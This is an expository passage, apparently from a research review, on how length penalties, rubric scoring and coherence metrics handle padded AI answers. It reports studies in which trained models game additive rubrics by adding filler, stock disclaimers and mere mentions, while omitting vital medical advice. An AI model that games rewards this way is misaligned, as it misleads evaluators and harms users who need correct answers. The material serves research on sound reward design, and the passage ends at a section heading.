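| Invented answer | Quality reward | Length relative to average | Subtraction ($\lambda$ = 0.8) | GR3 ($\alpha$ = 0.33) |
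|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough but padded | 0.90 | 1.9 | −0.62 | 0.55 |
| Good and shorter | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Nearly empty | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Subtracting a length penalty ranks the nearly empty answer first. A penalty of 0.3 would rank the good, shorter answer first, so the formula doesn't fail on every example. But in training, Li and colleagues found that every penalty they tried quickly shortened answers and also lowered the quality reward.

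The GR3 paper compares GR3 with ordinary GRPO, a common training method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. Both runs used the Skywork reward model. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval are sets of user requests on which a model judge compares answers.

| Chat model | Training | Arena-Hard score | Average tokens | AlpacaEval score | Average tokens |
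|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

With GR3, the larger model scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard than with ordinary training and used half as many tokens. The extra 1,165 tokens per answer from ordinary training therefore didn't improve its score on this benchmark. For the smaller model, ordinary training nearly tripled the length of AlpacaEval answers and lowered the score. These results are good reason to regard much of the added text as padding, although the scores come from model judges and nobody labelled the text itself.

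GR3 compares an answer's length with the lengths of other answers to the same prompt, which matters because hard questions need more text. In a separate experiment with reasoning models, Li and colleagues compared GR3 with a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens. The limit barely affected scores on MATH500, a set of mostly manageable maths problems (86.5, against 87.2 for ordinary training), but it lowered the score from 41.0 to 32.5 on the harder problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. GR3 scored 44.0 on those harder problems, and its answers averaged 8,760 tokens instead of 12,885.

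But GR3 does not measure which words are useful. If every answer in a group earns the same quality reward, the shortest scores highest, even if the others used their extra words well. Li and colleagues avoid one version of this problem by discarding groups in which every answer earns the maximum reward. With $\alpha$ set to 1.0 instead of 0.33, answers became much shorter, but training improved them little.

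### What else changes when answers get shorter?

A length penalty can change more than the length of answers. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and the Skywork reward model, subtracting $\lambda$ points of reward for every 100 tokens. They trained four models, differing only in random seed, at each of $\lambda = 0$, $4$ and $8$. The table shows averages for $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 8$.

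| Measure | No charge | Heaviest charge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Confidence that the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The last measure is the probability that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance is 0.5. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the correction a success.

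The models trained without a length penalty kept the accuracy and confidence they had before training, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a correction penalises one route to a high score, training can shift to another feature that the reward model also favours. Confidence is a plausible candidate because hedging takes words. Fein and colleagues had also found that reward models are biased against hedging, with the models' accuracy in choosing correct answers falling by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

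The loss of accuracy is large, but the evidence that pressure moved from length to confidence is weaker. Stated confidence rose by only four percentage points, and accuracy may have fallen because a small model does worse on open questions when trained to be brief. The experiment used one chat model, one reward model and a subtracted length penalty, the kind that failed for Li and colleagues. GR3 might avoid the problem, but Li and colleagues' chat results cover only benchmark scores and length, so they can't rule out a similar change in confidence.

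Flattery could also have increased. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to people describing a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged them at fault. Answers that took the person's side were 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour such answers. In the training experiment, however, flattery did not change significantly.

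### Corrections that pass their own test

Developers can also correct the reward model itself. Fein and colleagues average its internal activations for long correct answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and treat the result as the direction that represents length. If $\mathbf{p}$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation for a new answer, they remove the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along it before the reward model computes a score:

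$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{corrected}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

In their maths test, this narrowed the gap between concise and expanded solutions without reducing accuracy on the concise ones. It worked for both the old reward model, which favoured length, and the newer ones, which penalised it.

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) fit a smooth curve of reward against length and subtract it from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested both corrections on five reward models. On AlpacaEval answers, subtracting the curve reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, which looks like an almost complete fix.

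That correlation pools answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models gave longer answers lower scores after the correction, and for three of them the association was stronger than before. On maths problems, the correction strengthened the association between longer answers and higher scores for all four.

Suppose recipe requests get long answers with rewards around 8, and questions about capital cities get short answers with rewards around 5. Length and reward rise together in the pooled data, even if longer recipes get no more reward than shorter ones. Subtracting the pooled trend would then wrongly penalize the longer of two recipes.

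Training depends on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so Lamparth and colleagues tested the corrected reward models by having them choose the best of several answers. On AlpacaEval, the chosen answers got worse in two cases and better in two others. On maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points in one case. The correction by Fein and colleagues improved results for four of the five reward models. Fein and Lamparth led both papers, so they were partly re-testing their own method.

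Lamparth and colleagues also prove, more generally, that no score computed on a fixed collection of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in it. Their proof uses four starting chat models for which the corrected reward model looks identical on the collection but produces different outcomes in training. These differences don't show up in the collection because training leads each model to write answers that are not in it.

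They recommend using the corrected reward model either in a short training run or to choose the best of several answers, then measuring the resulting answers for quality, length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published works on reward bias they surveyed reported enough to meet this standard. It is a demanding one, and nobody can list every feature that might change. Twelve did measure the trained or selected answers and found an improvement, but they didn't track possible side effects. Their corrections may well be worth using, even if no one knows exactly what they changed.

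### Adjusting scores for length

Evaluators who compare finished models can leave the answers alone and adjust the scores. AlpacaEval originally reported how often a model judge preferred a model's answer to that of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is and the difference in length. In simplified form,

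$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(q + d)}}$$

where $q$ is the model's advantage for a given instruction and $d$ is the part of the prediction due to length. To get the adjusted win rate, they set $d$ to zero and average over the instructions. If $q$ is 0 and $d$ is 0.6, for example, the model wins 65% of the time before adjustment and 50% after it.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its regression-based length adjustment by asking one model to be more or less verbose. The model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before adjustment, but only from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The adjustment also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. This is strong evidence that the adjustment improves rankings of chat models, but it doesn't identify padding. If longer answers win because they contain more useful information, the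 regression can attribute some of that quality to length and remove it.

OpenAI uses a simpler adjustment for HealthBench Professional, which Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench Professional*, introduced as a test of tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. Physicians wrote a rubric for each task, and a model grades answers against it. If $s$ is the rubric score, from 0 to 1, and length is in characters, then

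$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - 0.0000294\,(\text{length} - 2000)$$

The table applies this to three answers with the same rubric score, using a scale of 0 to 100.

| Length in characters | Rubric score | Adjustment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | +2.9 | 62.9 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 5,000 | 60 | −8.8 | 51.2 |

Answers shorter than 2,000 characters therefore gain points. This also seems to happen on OpenAI's original HealthBench. LLMReference's *HealthBench* page lists a GPT-5.6 preview whose answers average 1,764 characters, with a score of 55.6 before adjustment and 57.0 after.

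There is a good case for such a blunt rule, because counting characters takes negligible compute, needs no judge, and gives a result anyone can check. A developer can dispute whether a paragraph is redundant, as Poddar and colleagues' two annotators often did, but not its character count. Developers also know the penalty in advance. Without one, a model loses nothing by adding a paragraph that might earn a point.

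The rule's weakness is that it penalizes useful and useless characters equally. In the answer about bread and refrigerators, deleting the sentence about the Roman baker's tomb would save 60 characters, counting one space, and reduce the penalty by 0.18 points. Deleting "The change runs faster at refrigerator temperature than at room temperature", which is half of the real answer, would reduce it by 0.23. A good rubric would deduct far more than that for the missing content, but nothing offsets the length penalty for a useful warning or reference that the rubric omits.

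A fixed penalty rate also has to suit the benchmark. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated a rate from data by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 506 to 1,905 characters, and Qwen3.8-Max's from about 824 to 2,519. Scores rose by an average of 5.8 points on a 100-point scale per 1,000 characters. This is roughly twice OpenAI's penalty, but the rates are not comparable because the answers were in Chinese, in which a character carries much more meaning than an English letter.

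Zhao and colleagues then used their estimate to adjust the scores of ten models. The ranking did not change on cases built from real laboratory reports. On standardised cases, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 45.3 to 40.7 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 44.2 to 45.6. Most of the ranking therefore did not depend on length. The researchers treat the adjustment as a check rather than a correction, because they estimated the rate from two models and applied it to all ten.

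### Writing to the formula

A published rate also gives developers something to optimise. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe how they shortened the answers of MDIA, TietAI's medical question-answering system, to suit HealthBench Professional. They told the parts of the system that write and check answers to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to "cut verbosity, never content". The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the adjusted score, with GPT-5.4 as the grader, rose from 61.66 to 62.72.

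Under the formula, removing 1,594 characters should have added 4.7 points, but the score rose by only 1.1, so the rubric score before adjustment apparently fell by about 3.6 points. The fall would be somewhat smaller if some answers already had the minimum score of zero, which the length penalty can't lower. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the reported score fell from 67.71 to 65.85. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so these differences are imprecise, but they suggest that the cuts removed some content the rubrics rewarded.

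Cruz and Rey-Blanco conclude that the shorter limit did not reduce the system's rubric points, citing a fall in the number of answers scoring zero from 83 to 80. This is weak evidence, because a smaller length penalty could lift a few poor answers above zero by itself, and the count reveals little about the other 440 or so answers. The shorter answers may still be better for a busy doctor, who might gladly give up a minor detail to read 36% less. The score can't be used to settle this, because OpenAI's penalty rate is based on an assumption about how much a reader's time is worth.

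The authors also criticise the penalty. They argue that it can discourage references, caveats and patient-specific warnings, and they suggest asking clinicians how quality changes with length. They work for TietAI and have an interest in how the benchmark scores its system, but their concern follows directly from the formula. In their data, answers under 2,000 characters, which the formula gives a bonus, had the lowest average rubric score, 0.47, while those of 4,000 to 5,000 characters averaged 0.71. Differences in the kinds of question asked may explain part of that gap.

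The length penalty is also small enough that some filler still raises the expected score. Suppose a rubric has 50 points and one item is worth 5. Meeting that item raises the score by 10 points on the 100-point scale, which offsets the penalty for about 3,400 extra characters. The penalty for a speculative paragraph of 500 characters is 1.5 points. If the paragraph has a one-in-five chance of meeting the item, it gains 2 points on average before the penalty. Adding such paragraphs therefore raises the expected score even though four out of five would miss the item, unless they risk breaking another rule in the rubric.

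## Why do checklists and rubrics invite filler?

A speculative paragraph can pay off on HealthBench Professional because the rubric adds up points for separate items. Developers also use rubrics like this as training rewards for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check whether an answer is right. A model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the share of the available points that the answer earns:

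$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault, and $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes adding or averaging scores this way as the default.

### Easy points can replace the vital one

Suppose someone asks, "There's a green spot on my loaf. Can I cut it off and eat the rest?" The safe answer is no, because mould can spread unseen through soft bread. The invented rubric below scores two answers. The first says this and explains why in two sentences. The second is long and discusses mould in general, but never tells the reader to throw the loaf away.

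| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the reader to throw the whole loaf away | 10 | Yes | No |
| Explains that mould can spread unseen | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Names a mould that grows on bread | 4 | No | Yes |
| Gives three tips for storing bread | 4 | No | Yes |
| Advises anyone who feels ill to see a doctor | 4 | No | Yes |
| Uses clear headings | 4 | No | Yes |
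| **Reward** | 30 | **14/30 = 0.47** | **20/30 = 0.67** |

The long answer loses 10 points by omitting the advice the reader asked for, then gains 16 from four items that almost any model could add. Training favours this trade-off because a model's expected reward is the weighted sum of its chances of meeting each criterion. Meeting either of two equally weighted criteria adds the same reward, even if one requires medical judgement and the other only a stock sentence.

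The short answer would score higher if the vital item had a weight above 16. But real rubrics can be much longer, which makes any single item easier to outweigh. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example of a rubric with 32 criteria for a question about pain after a car accident. The rubric has 233 points, so an item with a weight of 10 is worth only about 4% of the total.

Stated weights can also mislead when the judge gives graded scores instead of a yes or no. If meeting one criterion raises the judge's score by 30 on average and meeting another raises it by 10, the first has three times the influence at the same weight. A judge can probably decide more confidently whether an answer names a mould than whether its advice is sound, so criteria that are easy to judge may count for more than their weights suggest. Fan and colleagues tried to equalise these differences using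 the true labels, but the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% in one test, partly because the adjustment magnified errors on criteria where the judge's scores differed little.

### Most points are for including something

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model sort 12,956 rubric criteria by what a judge has to check. The criteria came from the rubrics for 500 questions in RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by containing something, and an absence-based criterion by avoiding a fault.

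| What the criterion checks | Example | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: a specific statement | Says why blood becomes more dilute in pregnancy | 49.4% |
| Presence: a list | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9% |
| Presence: style | Uses clear language without jargon | 11.3% |
| Presence: a safety disclaimer | Advises seeing a healthcare provider | 8.4% |
| Presence: a topic | Discusses treatment options | 3.3% |
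| Absence: a constraint | Does not invent eligibility rules | 5.0% |
| Absence: errors | Contains no incorrect medical statements | 3.6% |

Presence-based criteria had 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. The boundary is debatable, since avoiding jargon could count as an absence, but counting the whole style category as absence-based would still leave presence-based criteria with about 79%. The imbalance is understandable, since an expert can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could become bloated or misleading.

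Mahmoud and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, on medical and science questions with RubricHub rubrics. During training, either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B judged whether answers met the criteria, depending on the run. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the results but took no part in training. This helped the researchers distinguish the training judge's mistakes from weaknesses in the rubric itself.

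The weaker training judge made many mistakes, and the model learned to exploit them. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria, by weight, at the start and 65% at the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all the runs, 21.1% of the wrong credits went to answers that matched the broad topic of a criterion without making the required statement. A judge that made this mistake on the mould question could credit the long answer with the vital item only because it discusses whether mouldy bread is safe. Another 32.9% of the wrong credits went to answers that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion.

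Generic criteria such as "well-organized" make rubrics easier to game because the same trick works on every question. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and tested it on other medical questions. The score given by the training judge rose to 72%, while the score given by a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell. The researchers then tried ignoring a random half of the criteria at each training step so that the model could not rely on any one of them. This raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. The gain was larger in science, from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still fell well below its earlier peak.

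A better training judge does not solve the problem if the rubric favours worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked a panel of three judges to compare answers from the original model with answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

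| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The trained model met 42.5% of presence-based criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its rate on absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add with a stock sentence, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

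Even the judges without a rubric had instructions that defined conciseness as a quality and told them to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This standard is sensible, but it probably contributed to the size of the reversal. The same trained model did less badly on HealthBench questions, where its overall rating fell by 0.24 and its conciseness rating by 1.38. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this milder result fits HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on absence-based criteria. But those rubrics can't explain the smaller fall, because the model never trained on them and the judges did not see them.

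### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions and measured its HealthBench answers in two ways, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each question, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

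Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three training runs. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. A trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message. According to one criterion, a wordy or unclear referral could distract a parent from seeking care.

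The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measured how each edit changed the additive reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |
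| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

Deleting the key recommendation changed the reward no more than a harmless paraphrase did. An answer that dropped its most important sentence and added the name of one relevant item could score about six points higher.

Limiting length did not restore quality. All these training runs already had a length penalty for answers over 4,096 tokens. When the researchers also halved the maximum length, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only to 27.1. This shows that a model can write much less and still leave out or bury what matters. It doesn't show that length is harmless, because the shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the original length.

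### Paying for complete groups

The repair proposed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, divides a checklist into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group, which is known as conjunctive grouping. If group $k$ has total weight $W_k$, and $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$, the reward is

$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

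For a criterion that describes a fault, $q_i$ is 1 when the fault is absent. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of complying with criterion $i$, and suppose that these chances are independent. The expected reward then rises with $p_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{group}}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in k,\; j \ne i} p_j$$

The product is the chance that the answer meets every other criterion in the group, so meeting one criterion adds little to the expected score when the answer is likely to miss at least one of the others. In the mould example, explaining that mould spreads unseen is always worth 4/30, or 0.13, under the sum. If it shares a group with the advice to throw the loaf away, it is worth 14/30 times the chance that the answer also gives that advice. That is 0.05 at a 10% chance and 0.42 at 90%.

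Grouping can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. ProRubric therefore adds a failure clause to each group, naming a fault that loses the group's points whatever else the answer contains. For the car accident question, the group on possible causes fails if the answer offers only harmless explanations. The table below applies grouping and a failure clause to the mould answers. It pairs the advice with its reason, the mould's name with the storage tips, and the doctor with the headings. The failure clause is in the last group and applies if the answer doesn't begin with its advice.

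| Scoring method | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Groups | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Groups with the failure clause | 0.47 | 0.27 |

Grouping alone leaves the long answer ahead because the groups' points still add up. Real training showed the same limitation. ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8, compared with 26.0 for the sum, but this was still far below the untrained model's 54.1, and answers still averaged 9,800 characters. The untrained model's short, cautious answers helped its appropriateness score but missed most of the detailed criteria, so it wasn't better in every respect.

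The researchers also tried several other changes to the reward. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the untrained model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum with triple weight on critical items | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
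| Sum plus one criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric plus one criterion for appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Tripling the weight of critical items while removing all weight from formatting and duplicate criteria did not help. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group scored 36.3, so all-or-nothing scoring wasn't necessary.

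Strict rules can do harm. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, studied criteria that make sense only if another criterion is met, such as one that rewards using evidence, which depends on the facts being right. Cancelling all the dependent credit when the condition failed gave a HealthBench score of 54.6, below the 56.7 from a plain sum. Scaling the credit by the probability that the condition held gave 62.9. Model judges make mistakes, and under a strict rule one wrong verdict can remove credit that an answer deserves. The same risk applies to *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models to answer questions about images, in which one confirmed serious fault cancels all the positive credit.

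Another option is to give credit for optional points only after the answer has covered all the required ones. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) gives up to 0.8 for required points and then up to 0.2 for optional ones. If the advice and its reason are the required points in the mould example, the short answer scores 0.8 and the long one 0.4. But training Qwen3-4B on this score alone raised the average number of factual sentences in an answer from 16 to 36 and cut the share of answers with no unsupported sentence from 21.4% to 9.7%. Rewarding only the absence of unsupported sentences lowered the average to 11.7 factual sentences, and answers covered less of what the question required. The extra material from coverage training wasn't all filler, since a judge preferred the coverage-trained model's creative writing more often than the original model's.

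A simpler precaution is to remove criteria that are easy to meet. *Rubricon* (2026) recommends using as few criteria as necessary and leaving out basic ones that any existing model would pass. In the mould rubric, that would probably remove the criteria for headings and for advice to see a doctor.

### Missing penalties or additive scoring?

Even with an accurate training judge, a problem remains, which Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to rubrics that leave important faults unpenalised. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes most of the damage in medicine to adding up the points. A developer could address the first cause by writing more absence-based criteria, and the second by keeping the existing criteria and combining them differently.

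The strongest evidence against summing the criteria comes from grouping them without changing their wording. Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, and all three training runs with grouped criteria scored higher than any of the three that used a sum. Some of the other comparisons are weaker evidence because ProRubric's failure clauses add new penalties, and a judge that gives one overall score may penalize faults that the checklist doesn't mention.

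Missing criteria matter too. Adding one that required the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking recovered 8.2 points while keeping the sum, almost as much as grouping did. But the new criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria, so some of the gain may come from training on something close to the test. Combining the new criterion with ProRubric recovered 17.1 points, which suggests that the two repairs address partly different problems.

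Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, also improved rubrics while still averaging the scores. They had a language model look for bad answers that would earn full marks, then revised the rubric to catch them. One such answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia, an error the original rubric did not check for. Scoring with the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step, and training with them gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. These tests measured general quality rather than padding, but they show that better criteria can help even when the scores are still averaged.

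A sum of criterion scores may rank ordinary answers well and still be a poor training target. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the criteria fixed and tried four ways of weighting and combining the scores. Accuracy in choosing the better of two existing answers ranged only from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge and from 71.3% to 73.3% with another. These small differences don't refute the case against the sum, because none of the four methods required an answer to meet a whole group of criteria, and no model had been trained to exploit them.

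*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that Qwen3-4B's appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model, after it was trained to imitate answers that a rubric had picked as the best of six. Selecting from answers that a model would write anyway gives it much less opportunity to learn that filler raises its score.

Mahmoud and colleagues show that a model can improve on its rubric while getting worse by other standards. They trained once in each setting and never varied the share of absence-based criteria, so they can't show that missing penalties caused the decline, and they describe their evidence as correlational. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed the scoring rule while keeping the criteria and training method fixed, and repeated the main experiments three times, so it can attribute part of the damage to summing points, at least for its models and medical rubrics. Neither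 study justifies relying on penalties or grouping alone, since enough easy points can outweigh a penalty in a sum, and grouping needs someone to name the faults.

Both studies trained small models, mostly with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may meet the hard criteria more easily. Both also used model judges to compare answers before and after training. Appropriateness fell under all three judges, but by very different amounts: 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8.2 with Doubao-lite, which comes from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' labels almost as well as other physicians did overall (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), but noticeably less well on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

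### Extra material is not always filler

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found much greater damage in medicine than elsewhere. The researchers trained separate models for four kinds of task and judged each on 200 prompts, using four general criteria for appropriateness. They also repeated the editing test, this time comparing the reward for merely naming an item with the reward for adding correct, relevant but unrequested material.

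| Task | Change in appropriateness | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The science criteria asked for things like derivations, which a model can't satisfy by mentioning a term. It could still earn points by adding real explanations, and its answers became more complete but less focused. Judges without a rubric disagreed about whether this was an improvement. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 151 and the trained one in 15. Grouping the original science criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric's rewritten groups.

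In writing, appropriateness improved even in the model trained with a sum, and the researchers don't know why. The science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question, compared with 27 to 32 for the other tasks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's design. On ResearchQA, a set of questions that call for broad research surveys, the model trained with a sum covered slightly more than the one trained with ProRubric (62.9 against 61.1). A reader who wanted a survey might reasonably choose the longer answer.

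## Can coherence metrics find text that does not belong?

Coherence metrics score how well the parts of a text fit together, so, unlike a rubric, they can penalise a digression that no one has written a criterion against. Some track the people and things a text mentions, some measure logical relations between sentences, and others compare passages using numbers a language model computes from them. The best can detect a sentence from another document. They are much worse at detecting padding that stays on the subject, and several give higher scores to repetitive text.

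### Following the entities

In centering theory, which Barbara Grosz and colleagues published in 1995, each sentence has one entity at its centre of attention. The grammatical subject of a sentence usually ranks highest, followed by the object and then the other entities. The centre of the next sentence is the highest-ranked of these entities that it mentions again. A text is easier to follow when the centre stays the same.

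Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata turned this idea into a measurement, the entity grid. As *Coherence Modeling of Asynchronous Conversations* (2018) explains, the grid has a row for each sentence and a column for each entity. A cell contains S if the entity is a subject, O if it is an object, X if it has another role, and a dash if it is absent. If an entity appears twice in a sentence, the cell keeps the higher-ranked role, in the order S, O, X. The grid below covers five entities in the bread answer and treats "fridge" and "refrigerator" as one entity.

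| Sentence | Bread | Starch | Fridge | Tomb | Freezer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Storage is an interesting subject | X | – | – | – | – |
| 2. Starch returns to a firm form | S | S | – | – | – |
| 3. The change is faster in the cold | – | – | X | – | – |
| 4. Stale bread is less fresh | S | – | – | – | – |
| 5. Starch hardens sooner in a fridge | – | S | X | – | – |
| 6. The baker's tomb is in Rome | – | – | – | S | – |
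| 7. A freezer stops the hardening | S | – | – | – | S |
| 8. A full freezer survives a power cut | – | – | – | – | S |

A transition is the sequence of roles that an entity has in $k$ consecutive sentences. With four possible entries per cell, there are $4^k$ kinds of transition, or 16 for neighbouring pairs. The model represents a text by the share of each kind:

$$P(\text{transition}) = \frac{\text{number of times it occurs}}{\text{number of transitions in the grid}}$$

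This grid has 35 transitions. In 17 of them the entity is absent from both sentences, and only two carry an entity from one sentence to the next. Bread carries over between the first two sentences, and the freezer between the last two, which are the least relevant to the question. The two sentences that answer the question share no entity in the grid, because "the change" refers to the hardening of starch without naming it. The grid therefore shows stronger continuity within the padding than within the answer.

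Repeating a sentence can also make a text score as more coherent. If a writer pasted a copy of sentence 2 directly after the original, bread and starch would each be the subject of two sentences in a row. The share of subject-to-subject transitions, which centering theory associates with coherence, would rise from 1/35 (3%) to 3/40 (7.5%).

Grids also work poorly on ordinary writing. *Coherence Models for Dialogue* (2018) notes that they cover only neighbouring sentences and leave too little data in most cells. In *Discourse Coherence in the Wild* (2018), they often barely beat the baseline on everyday texts because few entities carried over from one sentence to the next. Some later versions feed the grid into a neural network (*Rethinking Coherence Modeling*, 2020). But according to *A Unified Neural Coherence Model* (2019), these networks pool information from the whole document, which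 makes them insensitive to a mismatch at a single point.

A different extension is the entity graph, which links any two sentences that share an entity, however far apart they are. *Entropy and Graph Based Modelling of Document Coherence using Discourse Entities* (2015) points out that the graph therefore covers the whole document. In the bread answer, it would isolate only the sentence about the tomb. That is correct, since the sentence is irrelevant, but the other five padded sentences would remain connected.

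### Relations between sentences

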